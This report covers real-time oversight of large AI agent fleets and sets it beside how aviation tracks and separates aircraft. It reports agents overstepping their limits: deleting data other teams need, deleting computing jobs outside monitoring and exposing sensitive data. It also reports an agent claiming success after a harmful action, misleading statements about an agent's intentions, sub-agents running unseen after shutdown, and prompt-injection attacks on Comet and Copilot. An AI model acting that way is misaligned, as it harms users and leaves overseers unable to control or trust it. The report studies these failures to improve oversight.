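# Real-time oversight of large fleets of AI agents

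## What it means to supervise a fleet of agents

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. For example, an agent can send an email as well as draft it, while a chatbot can only write the draft. Companies adopted agents quickly in 2025 and 2026, mainly for writing software, and a few now run thousands at once. An organisation's fleet is all the agents it runs or is responsible for at a given time. Real-time oversight means observing these agents while they work, detecting problems, and intervening before harm occurs or spreads.

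Responsibility for an agent usually falls on the developer, who builds the model or the agent, and the deployer, who puts it to work. The same company can fill both roles.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a deployer asks an agent to find out why last night's sales report failed to run and fix it. The model first generates a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem. In this case, the chain of thought leads to checking the server's log first, because the log should show the cause. The model then produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and the input for it, here to read the log file. Each tool call is one action by the agent on the outside world. The model only writes the request; ordinary software around the model carries it out and returns the result as more text, which in this case shows that the disk is full.

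The agent adds that result to the instruction and its earlier reasoning, and uses all of it as input for the next round. A second call lists the largest folders on the disk, including one named "old_exports". A third call deletes that folder. A fourth runs the report again, this time successfully, and the agent ends with a message that the job is done. The whole task might take a minute.

The third call is the most worrying because, if another team still needed the folder, the agent has destroyed that team's work and still reports success in its closing message. The first two calls only read something, while the last two changed something. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, uses this distinction to sort tools into perception tools, which access and read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools,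 which modify the world outside the agent. An agent without action tools can mislead its user but cannot delete anything. Reading is also risky, because a web page or an email can contain text that an attacker planted to redirect the agent.

A second program can inspect a tool call after the model produces it and hold it back before the software executes it. Such a program is a monitor, meaning software that examines agents' behaviour and raises alerts to signal that a tool call, or a series of them, needs review. A monitor can also examine the chain of thought, though this text may not reflect everything that drives the action.

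Longer tasks are more likely to go wrong because each step is another chance for an error, as Chace (2026) points out in *We're flying blind on agents*, and errors can compound. If errors were independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a four-step task without error 96% of the time, but a sixty-step task only 55% of the time. In practice, errors are not independent and agents often correct their own mistakes, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect. Many deployers keep tasks short for this or similar reasons. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of deployers restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

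Some agents work for much longer without interruption. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of the AI developer Anthropic's research on its coding agent Claude Code, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. They shortened slightly from mid-January 2026, which Anthropic tentatively attributed to a doubling of the user base and a shift from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

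### How many agents there are

Nobody has a full count of AI agents. Chace describes three partial views: analysts survey the market, developers see the traffic to their own models, and cloud companies see the agents that customers register on their platforms. No independent party combines these views, and none of them includes an agent that runs on a company's own machines with a freely downloadable model.

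The largest well-documented fleet belongs to Anthropic. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, lists the oversight of agents as one of three things about AI development that the public should be able to track. In August, by Anthropic's own count, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its main internal platform, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

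Most organisations are far from that scale. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports data that Nudge Security, a security vendor, gathered from its customers' systems. Among organisations with any agents, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Nudge Security probably counted agents that someone had set up, whereas Anthropic counts agents working at the same time, so the figures are not directly comparable. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by Inc. Russia, about 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, 43% were expanding their use, and 42% were testing a small number.

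The consultancy Gartner projected in April 2026 that the average Fortune 500 company would go from fewer than 15 agents in 2025 to more than 150,000 in 2028, according to Exame's *Gartner prevê explosão de agentes de IA nas empresas* (2026). This forecast of more than ten-thousandfold growth in three years is not a sound basis for deciding how large a control room should be. The accompanying figure that only 13% of organisations thought they had adequate governance for their agents may be more useful.

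What agents can do has changed along with their number. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the prevailing standard for connecting agents to outside systems. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, mostly because of tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

This is a rough measure, because a download shows that someone installed a package but not how often an agent then called its tools. Stein could match download records to only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers, the small programs that bundle tools, and had to count every tool on a server as used once per installation. The data also lean towards software developers trying things out. Among all published tools, downloaded or not, 36% are action tools. The shift from reading to acting is too large for these weaknesses to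 explain, but the 65% figure does not estimate the share of tool calls that change something.

### The example fleet

A fleet of 30,000 agents, each making 60 tool calls an hour, would make 1.8 million calls an hour, or 500 every second.

The fleet size comes from Anthropic's figure, but the rate of one call per agent per minute is an assumption. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. A billion decisions spread over 30,000 agents and the month's 744 hours is about 45 per agent per hour, so the assumed 60 calls an hour is of the right order of magnitude. This check is rough because a "decision" in Anthropic's count may not correspond exactly to a tool call, and the billion may include agents on other platforms.

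### What changes when thousands run at once

As a fleet grows, its supervisors first lose the ability to read every tool call. Someone who needs ten seconds to read and judge a call can get through 360 in an hour. The example fleet would need 5,000 such people on duty at all times, working without pausing. The median organisation in Nudge Security's data has seven agents. If they worked at the same rate without a break, they would make 420 calls an hour, which is still more than one person could review.

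So software does most of the reviewing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that every action on Anthropic's platform passes through a monitor before execution, usually within seconds, and that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A separate system analyses activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. These figures don't measure how much harmful behaviour both systems missed, which matters more and is much harder to determine.

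Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer of the security company HackerOne, told IT Brew that agents will move too fast for a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each decision, and that people should instead design and watch over the safeguards (*AI agents learned to talk big in 2026*, 2026). HackerOne sells security services and so has an interest in promoting this view, but the arithmetic above also suggests that people can't approve every action one at a time.

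Agents in a fleet also share disks, databases, accounts and work queues. An action that makes sense for one agent's task can ruin another's, as with the deleted folder. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an episode, discussed in ai.rud.is (2026), in which an agent running outside the company's monitoring deleted many computing jobs, probably by mistake while clearing its own. People learned of it only from the damage.

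Agents are also more likely than employees to repeat one another's mistakes. Different people tend to make different mistakes, and a bad habit stays mostly with the person who has it, but many agents run on the same few models. Stein warns that a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it, and that a single bad update could cause failures in many places at once. Suppose that agents in the example fleet mistake a folder in use for a disposable one once in 100,000 calls. A single agent would make this mistake about once in ten weeks of continuous work, while the fleet would make it 18 times an hour. Stein acknowledges that the most dramatic scenarios of shared failure, such as financial agents causing a bank run by all withdrawing money at once, remain mostly theoretical.

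### Oversight in real time

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes the aim as being able to observe agents after deployment, detect failures, and intervene before things go wrong. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines the narrower task of failure detection, in which automated systems track an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or pass the matter to a person.

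Oversight should ideally prevent harm, but limiting the damage also counts. Srikumar and Nguyen describe an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The intervention ended the exposure but came too late to prevent it. How quickly "real-time" oversight must act depends on the harm. A monitor has to catch a deletion before it runs, but a slow build-up of unnecessary jobs can wait half an hour. Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, with stronger checks where the stakes are high, the action is hard to reverse, or the agent has wide freedom in its use of tools.

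Before release, developers and deployers test the agent on sample tasks and correct the faults they find, which prevents the harm those faults would have caused. But a trial of 10,000 tool calls would miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 calls about nine times in ten, and the example fleet makes 10,000 calls in 20 seconds. Testers also cannot reproduce every folder, web page and email that an agent will meet, some of which come from attackers. Srikumar and Nguyen describe two cases in products that had gone through safety testing at large companies. Instructions hidden in a web page steered Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract login details, and a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker email the agent instructions that made it send out a user's sensitive files.

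Reviewing an incident afterwards does not restore a deleted folder. With good records, though, an investigator can establish which agent deleted it and why, and the finding can improve later tests and monitors.

Constraining what agents can do reduces the number of actions that need watching, but it can't replace monitoring. Deployers can run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to live systems, or withhold dangerous tools from it. But an agent whose job is to repair a live server has to be able to change that server, so those changes still need monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen give a different reason for monitoring, which is that constraints assume you can predict failures, whereas monitoring exists for the ones you can't. This is only half convincing, because monitoring also depends on some idea of what trouble looks like and may miss a failure that nobody imagined.

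Few companies have the means to do this yet. In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen wrote that no mature monitoring infrastructure existed for the volume and complexity of agents then being deployed, although regulators already assumed it did. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Anthropic's figures from two months later show that one well-resourced developer can at least put a monitor in front of every action on a large platform.

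### The jobs of oversight

The work divides into seven jobs, each of which depends on some of those before it.

1. Identify. The deployer needs to know which agents are running, who answers for each, and what each can reach. This is less trivial than it sounds: many agents run on the login of the employee who set them up, and the logs then show the employee, as Help Net Security reports.
2. Detect. Monitors pick out the few tool calls, among millions, that may cause harm.
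3. Review. Supervisors, the people who watch agents and can intervene, judge the alerts that monitors raise. Their attention is limited, so someone has to decide what deserves it.
4. Separate. Agents that share systems have to stay far enough apart that they cannot interfere with one another.
5. Stop. Someone, or some mechanism, has to be able to pause or shut down one agent or thousands, and to undo what they did where that is possible.
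6. Record. An activity log stores each agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results, with times and identifiers.
7. Investigate. After an incident, an event in which an agent's behaviour directly or indirectly causes harm, people work out what happened and what to change. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the best-known example.

Air traffic control already does most of these jobs for aircraft: transponders identify each aircraft to controllers, separation rules keep aircraft apart, and flight recorders preserve evidence for investigators. Chace uses the comparison to criticize companies that fly a growing fleet of black boxes with no air traffic control. Others see aviation as a model because it lets a few people oversee many fast-moving machines with very few accidents.

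## How aviation tracks aircraft and keeps them apart

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes aviation's three layers of protection against mid-air collisions. The first is strategic planning, which arranges routes and altitudes before take-off so that most aircraft never come near one another. The second is tactical separation, in which air traffic controllers direct aircraft in flight to keep a minimum distance between them. If both of these fail, collision avoidance equipment in the cockpit takes effect in roughly the last minute before a possible collision. Planners need to know hours in advance where an aircraft is going, while the cockpit equipment needs only its current position and movement.

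### The flight plan

Before an airliner takes off, its operator files a flight plan. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigator's account of a 2002 collision over Überlingen, lists what both aircraft's plans contained: the departure airport and time, cruising speed and altitude, the route as a series of named points and airways, the destination, the expected flight time, and an alternate airport. A controller can use this information to anticipate where an aircraft will be and notice when it goes somewhere else.

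Plans change in flight. Controllers first cleared the Boeing 757 in the Überlingen collision to 32,000 feet and then, at its pilot's request, to 36,000 feet. They also gave both aircraft shortcuts. A plan therefore shows what the crew intended at take-off, and controllers update it by radio.

Planning also includes designing the airspace. Eastbound aircraft fly at odd thousands of feet and westbound aircraft at even thousands, so aircraft flying in opposite directions are vertically separated before anyone gives an instruction. This helps less where paths cross. At Überlingen, one aircraft was flying north and the other west, and both had planned to cruise at 36,000 feet. The controller had a strip summarising each flight, but BFU found that he could have recognised the conflict only by comparing the strips with the radar display.

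### Radar, transponders and ADS-B

Early pilots avoided one another by sight, and the first recorded mid-air collision came in 1910. From the 1930s, pilots could report their positions by radio. After the Second World War, primary radar let controllers follow aircraft without these reports. It sends out radio pulses and determines an aircraft's distance from the delay of the echo and its bearing from the direction of the antenna. The aircraft doesn't have to cooperate, so its crew cannot hide it by switching off equipment. But the controller sees only a blip, without the aircraft's identity or altitude.

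Secondary radar sends an interrogation signal to a transponder, a radio on the aircraft that automatically replies with a code identifying the aircraft and, since the 1970s, its altitude. Once ground computers had altitudes as well as positions, they could warn controllers of conflicts. Each Mode S transponder, a type developed in the 1980s, has its own address, so a radar can interrogate one aircraft at a time in a crowded sky. Aircraft can also interrogate each other's Mode S transponders and use them to exchange short messages.

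Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B, uses the same data link but needs no interrogation. The aircraft determines its position by satellite navigation and periodically broadcasts it with its identity and velocity. Sending these messages is called "ADS-B Out", and receiving them in the cockpit is called "ADS-B In". Since January 2020, US rules have required ADS-B Out above 10,000 feet and around busy airports, with an exemption for sensitive military flights.

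Transponders and ADS-B give far more information than primary radar, but only if the equipment works and the crew leaves it on. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, describes one failure in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). The transponder on the army helicopter in the January 2025 collision near Washington had wrong settings and a broken solder joint, and it sent the wrong address and no ADS-B messages. Investigators found no ADS-B data from the helicopter after the transponder was installed in April 2023, so the fault had probably gone unnoticed for almost two years.

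Collision avoidance equipment guards against bad data by checking one source against another. Before acting on the position another aircraft broadcasts over ADS-B, it must confirm that position by interrogating the aircraft's transponder. Gliders and ultralights may have no transponder, so other aircraft need onboard radar or cameras to detect them.

### Controllers and the separation minima

Each controller is responsible for a block of airspace, called a sector, and agrees with neighbouring controllers where and at what altitude an aircraft will pass from one sector to the next. Away from airports, aircraft typically have to stay at least 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so one may fly directly above another.

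The minimum separation depends on how well controllers can track the aircraft. On the night of the Überlingen collision, the control centre in Zurich was running its radar in a reduced mode and had raised the horizontal minimum from 5 to 7 nautical miles. In the busy airspace around Washington, the minimum between an airliner on an instrument flight plan and a helicopter flying visually is 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Under visual separation, a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it, and no fixed minimum applies.

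A controller has to find a conflict well before two aircraft reach the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles (9.3 km). Two airliners flying head-on at 250 metres a second each close at 500 metres a second, and cover that distance in about 18.5 seconds. In that time a controller would have to notice the problem, decide what to do and say it, and a crew would have to understand and turn or descend. At Überlingen the controller's first instruction took almost eight seconds to say. To have two minutes before the aircraft reach the minimum, the controller has to spot the conflict when they are still 69 km apart.

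Controllers also learn to give instructions that remain safe even if no others follow. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British air traffic service NATS teaches this. If a climbing aircraft would cross another's path, the trainee clears it to climb only to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. The two then stay apart even if the radio fails or the trainee turns to something else.

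Computers predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, but people still decide what to do about them. According to Carvell and colleagues, no system that automates these decisions is in operation, despite more than 50 years of research.

The automatic conflict alert is a safety net for controllers who miss something. The American version runs three algorithms in parallel, which check whether aircraft are on converging straight paths, whether a manoeuvre will bring them together, and whether they are already too close. Any of them can trigger the same sound and flashing letters, so the alert doesn't show the controller how serious the conflict is.

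Most of these alerts aren't useful. Allendoerfer and colleagues, whose 2007 study Homendy cites, examined 607 alerts from 22 American control facilities. Controllers didn't respond to 44% of the alerts around airports, in many cases because the problem had already gone away. When controllers did act, they had done so before the alert in 67% of cases. An estimated 81–87% of alerts were nuisance alerts. No errors resulted from ignoring alerts, but so many needless ones may make people slow to respond to those that matter.

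### How TCAS works

After collisions above San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, the United States required large aircraft to carry collision avoidance equipment that works independently of air traffic controllers. This equipment, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), came into wide use in the mid-1990s, and international rules now require it on aircraft that have more than 19 seats or weigh more than 5,700 kg.

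TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft every five seconds, or every second if one looks threatening. The time a reply takes gives the distance, and the reply itself contains the altitude. TCAS then projects both flight paths forward on the assumption that neither aircraft will change speed or direction. If r is the position of the other aircraft relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, the time to closest approach is

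t = −(r · v) / |v|²

In a head-on encounter, the time to closest approach is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. If both this time and the predicted distance at closest approach fall below set limits, TCAS first issues a traffic alert, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise change vertical speed.

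TCAS chooses the advisory in two steps. It first compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance at closest approach. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives the required distance. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required distance is 400 feet and the better direction is down. Climbing more slowly or levelling off would leave too little distance. Descending at 1,500 feet a minute would leave enough, so TCAS advises that rate rather than 2,500.

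These calculations leave little time for delay. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from their closest approach. If one begins descending at 1,500 feet a minute after a five-second delay, it can open a gap of at most 500 feet in the remaining 20 seconds. If the advisory came ten seconds later, the gap would be at most 250 feet.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, they must not choose the same direction. The aircraft with the lower Mode S address chooses first and sends the other a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend". The other may then choose any manoeuvre that complies. This is simpler and requires less communication than having both aircraft pool their data and compute the best joint solution.

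Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and by about 62 if both do and both crews follow their advisories.

### How ACAS X works

TCAS is a large collection of if-then rules, and small changes to them can have hard-to-predict effects. As traffic grew, TCAS also produced too many nuisance alerts. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table that engineers compute in advance. For each situation, the table gives an expected penalty for every possible advisory, including no advisory, and the equipment picks the option with the lowest penalty.

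In the version for airliners, five variables define a situation: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A probabilistic model describes what may happen next, including random changes in the other aircraft's speed and variation in the pilot's response time. Engineers assign a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

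They then work backwards from the moment of the possible collision, using a method called dynamic programming. The costs of the final situations are known. The expected cost of taking action a one step earlier, in situation s, is

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ follows, and the minimum is the cost of the best action a′ available in s′. Repeating this calculation step by step fills the table.

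The relative penalties assigned to collisions and advisories determine how readily ACAS X intervenes. If a collision carried a penalty of 10,000 units and an advisory a penalty of one, an advisory would be worthwhile whenever it reduced the probability of a collision by more than one in 10,000. Raising the penalty for advisories reduces nuisance alerts but increases the risk of a collision.

Some of the results are not obvious. When the other aircraft is still some way off and at nearly the same altitude, waiting can be best because it is not yet clear whether that aircraft will pass above or below. The table also gives no advisory when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending could prevent it.

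The sensors do not measure the situation exactly, so ACAS X weights the costs in the table by the likelihood of each of several possible situations. In the rare case that there is more than one other aircraft, it finds the worst outcome of each manoeuvre against any of them and chooses the manoeuvre whose worst outcome is least bad.

The probabilities come from records of real traffic. Researchers used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States to model how aircraft behave near one another, and used these models to generate test encounters. For new types of aircraft there may be too little data, and designers then have to rely on expert judgement.

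### How much the risk fell

Between 1970 and 2025, worldwide jet traffic grew eightfold to more than 75 million flight hours a year, while the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100. The rate is now about one per 650 million flight hours, or one collision about every nine years at today's traffic. At the 1970 rate, 1970's traffic would have produced more than one a year. The current rate is based on very few accidents, so a single collision can change it noticeably.

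The improvement cannot be credited to any one layer. TCAS spread only in the mid-1990s, after altitude-reporting transponders, ground-based alerts and Mode S had arrived. Training and procedures also improved throughout. The factor of 62 is an estimate from simulations in which both aircraft have TCAS and both crews follow its instructions, which is not always true in practice.

A rough calculation also suggests that planning and control contributed a good deal. If aircraft flew at random in the same volume of air, eight times the traffic would mean about eight times the risk per flight hour. To reduce the rate a hundredfold despite that increase, the layers together would have had to cut the risk about 800-fold. Even if TCAS delivered its full factor of 62, something else would have to account for the remaining factor of 13. Real traffic is not random, so these numbers are only illustrative.

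### Überlingen, 2002: contradictory instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS and were under the control of the Zurich centre. The table follows the BFU's reconstruction.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to phone Zurich but can't get through |
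| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; both start descending |
| 32 | A conflict alert sounds in the Zurich control room, but nobody notices it |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio; the controller does not take it in |
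| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft's operations manual supported him, because it gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

Either solution would probably have worked alone. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below the altitude where both had been cruising, so if one had descended and the other had stayed level, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. The two TCAS units coordinated correctly with each other, but the controller was not part of that coordination, and no system automatically showed him what TCAS had advised.

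Several safeguards had already failed on the ground. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert without the controller's knowledge. The main telephone lines were out of service and the backup was faulty. The controller was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years.

BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS advisory even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would be dangerous. It also recommended that TCAS send its advisories to controllers automatically. The first recommendation became established practice, and by 2025 the American airline involved in the Washington collision was training its crews to follow TCAS over the controller.

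### MH370, 2014: an aircraft nobody was tracking

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. About 40 minutes after take-off, its transponder stopped transmitting, and the aircraft disappeared from civilian controllers' screens. Military primary radar recorded it turning back across the Malay Peninsula, but nobody acted on this at the time. A satellite link kept exchanging brief automatic signals with the aircraft for several hours. The signals did not include its position, but investigators later used their timing and frequency to infer that it had flown to the southern Indian Ocean. Searches that ended in 2017 and 2018 did not find the main wreckage.

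Without the transponder, controllers lost the aircraft's identity and altitude, and they lost its position once it was beyond radar range. The flight recorders went down with the aircraft.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, responded with two tracking requirements. Airlines must now obtain an aircraft's position at least every 15 minutes over oceanic areas where controllers don't already receive it that often. Newly built large airliners in distress must automatically transmit information that gives their position at least once a minute. At 250 metres a second, an aircraft covers 225 km in 15 minutes but only 15 km in one minute, so distress tracking greatly reduces the area to search. Both requirements are meant to help rescuers and investigators find aircraft, not to keep aircraft apart.

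### Washington, 2025: all three layers fail

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes failures in planning, control and collision avoidance.

The planning failure was a helicopter route that ran beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing aircraft over the eastern shore of the river. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had not regularly reviewed the route as its rules required. Most of the army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying at or below the published altitude kept them clear of airliners. The helicopter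 was also above that altitude, because its crew did not know how large its altimeters' permitted errors could be.

Controllers in the area relied on visual separation to keep traffic moving. Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet. It was dark, and the jet was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of several aircraft approaching the airport. The instructor pilot said he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it. Because of a poor radio connection, the crew also didn't hear the word "circling", from which they would have known that the jet was turning towards a different runway.

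A conflict alert sounded less than half a minute before impact. The controller, who was handling both helicopters and airliners, responded about six seconds later by asking whether the helicopter had the jet in sight. He then told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone aboard the helicopter pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. According to Homendy, the controller should have warned both crews and told them to turn, climb or descend.

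The jet's TCAS issued a traffic alert about 19 seconds before the collision. It did not advise a manoeuvre, because it suppresses such advisories below 900 feet during descent to limit nuisance alerts near airports. The crew had been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone, and they saw the helicopter only about a second before impact.

Investigators simulated what other equipment would have done. With ADS-B In, the jet's crew could have first been alerted 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB did not count the helicopter's missing ADS-B signal among the causes, because the jet could not have received it. ACAS X with today's altitude limit would have alerted the crew about eight seconds earlier than TCAS, but still without advising a manoeuvre. Lowering the limit to 300 feet in the simulation cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. This result is for one accident,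 and the FAA would still have to establish whether the lower limit causes too many unnecessary manoeuvres elsewhere.

Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on the two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of an airliner 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. The FAA had radar data showing these encounters but did not use it to track them until after the accident.

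## Why general-purpose agents are harder to supervise than aircraft

Airliners all do much the same thing, so supervisors can apply common rules to them, but agents vary far more in what they do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for those tasks, from general-purpose agents such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet for almost any purpose. The table compares airliners and general-purpose agents, along with self-driving cars and small drones, which fall between them in several respects.

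| Property | Airliner | Self-driving car or small drone | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A few numbers for position and motion | The same, plus the surroundings | Everything the agent has read and every system it can change |
| Next minute | Physics confines it to a small area | Physics sets limits, but it can stop or turn quickly | Any tool calls its permissions allow |
| Distance | Miles and feet | Metres, but the safe gap depends on the situation | No agreed measure |
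| Intent | A filed flight plan, updated by radio | A programmed route | A written plan that may change or mislead |
| Number | Changes only with take-offs and landings | Changes only when an operator sends one out | Agents can start other agents |
| Common faults | Shared within an aircraft type | Shared by vehicles with the same software | Shared by all agents on one model, and partly across models |
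| Hostile input | False positions or messages | Misleading signs or signals | Any text may contain instructions |
| Pausing | Impossible in flight | A car can pull over and a quadrotor can hover | Usually possible between tool calls |

### State and prediction

A system's state is the information needed to predict what it will do next. ACAS X, the newer collision avoidance equipment, uses five variables to describe an encounter between airliners. According to Katz and colleagues, the version that advises drones to turn uses seven: the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose vertical separation. Engineers keep the list short because each variable multiplies the size of the table they must compute. With ten values per variable, five variables give 100,000 situations and seven give 10 million.

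Nobody has agreed on such a list for agents. An agent's next tool call can depend on anything it has read during the task, and the call's effect depends on the systems it reaches. In the sales-report example, the harm depended on whether another team still needed the folder, which the agent never checked.

Physics also limits where an airliner can go. At 250 metres a second and a bank of no more than 30 degrees, it can turn by about 78 degrees in a minute. If it holds its speed, after that minute it will be 14 to 15 km from where it started, in a direction within 39 degrees of its original course. An agent with 20 tools can make 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, different sequences of ten calls. That count leaves out the arguments, which are the inputs to each call, such as the name of the folder to delete. A command-line tool adds more possibilities, because the agent can use it to run any program on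 the machine.

Most of these sequences never occur. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced the recorded runs in twelve public datasets to sequences of action types, such as "search" and "edit", and mapped which type follows which. Each map had only 7 to 43 states, one for each action type plus a starting state. Knowing the previous action reduced the uncertainty about the next by 51–68%. If a reduction of 60% applied to 20 equally likely tools, the 10¹³ sequences would shrink to about 160,000 typical ones.

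The harm an action does often depends more on its context than on its type. On a map of action types, deleting an unused folder and deleting one that another team needs are the same step.

An agent that repeats a task does not always produce the same result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, with output randomness set to zero where they could. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar types of action each time, but in a different order. The study covered only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each.

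Predicting whether a run will fail is useful only if the prediction depends on that run. The maps of Cho and colleagues helped to rank failing runs above successful ones with a score of up to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor scored 0.841 on a set of programming tasks using only the properties of the task, before the agent had started. A high score may therefore mean only that the predictor recognises hard tasks, which would not help a supervisor decide which of a hundred agents on the same task needs attention. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents' uncertainty partway through long research tasks poorly predicted the outcome, because the agents often changed approach later.

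### Distance

A minimum separation of five nautical miles is useful because it means the same thing for any two airliners, and because the distance between them changes slowly enough for a controller to react. Agents have no equivalent measure, since two agents can overwrite the same customer record from different continents or run on the same machine and share nothing. An agent that has worked alone for an hour can also open a shared database with its next call, so a supervisor may not see a conflict developing.

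Researchers have tried to define a distance for a single agent's progress. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a model that represents the history of each run as a point, and places runs heading for success far from those heading for failure. For each new task, the method needs a batch of finished runs labelled as successes or failures. Air traffic controllers would have a similar problem if they had to work out a new separation minimum for every route from earlier flights, some of which had crashed. The method also measures how much a run resembles failed attempts at the same task, not how close the agent is to damaging another agent's work.

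### Plans and intentions

A flight plan has a fixed format, and a controller can compare it with the aircraft's position on radar. An agent's plan is ordinary text, and a plan to "free up disk space" could justify deleting almost anything. Agents also have good reasons to change their plans. For example, an agent should drop the deletion if the disk turns out not to be full. Departing from a plan is therefore weaker evidence of trouble for an agent than for an aircraft.

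An agent's reports about its intentions can also be false. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts a trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. This may not have been deliberate deception, but a supervisor who relied on the agent's stated plan would still have been misled.

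Intentions can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) warns that context may be compressed and permissions misread. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old exports except those the finance team uses, and the agent tells a second agent only to delete old exports. The second agent would delete the finance team's exports even though it followed its instructions exactly.

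### Agents that start other agents

Unlike aircraft, some agents can start others, which increases the number that must be supervised. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, identifies five that can start sub-agents to handle part of a task. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the model decides when to do so. Google's Gemini CLI gives each sub-agent a deadline and a maximum number of turns.

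If an agent starts three others, and each new agent does the same, there are 364 agents after five generations. The supervisor also needs to know when each agent stops running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the risk that sub-agents an organisation believes it has shut down keep running unseen and taking actions for which the organisation is responsible.

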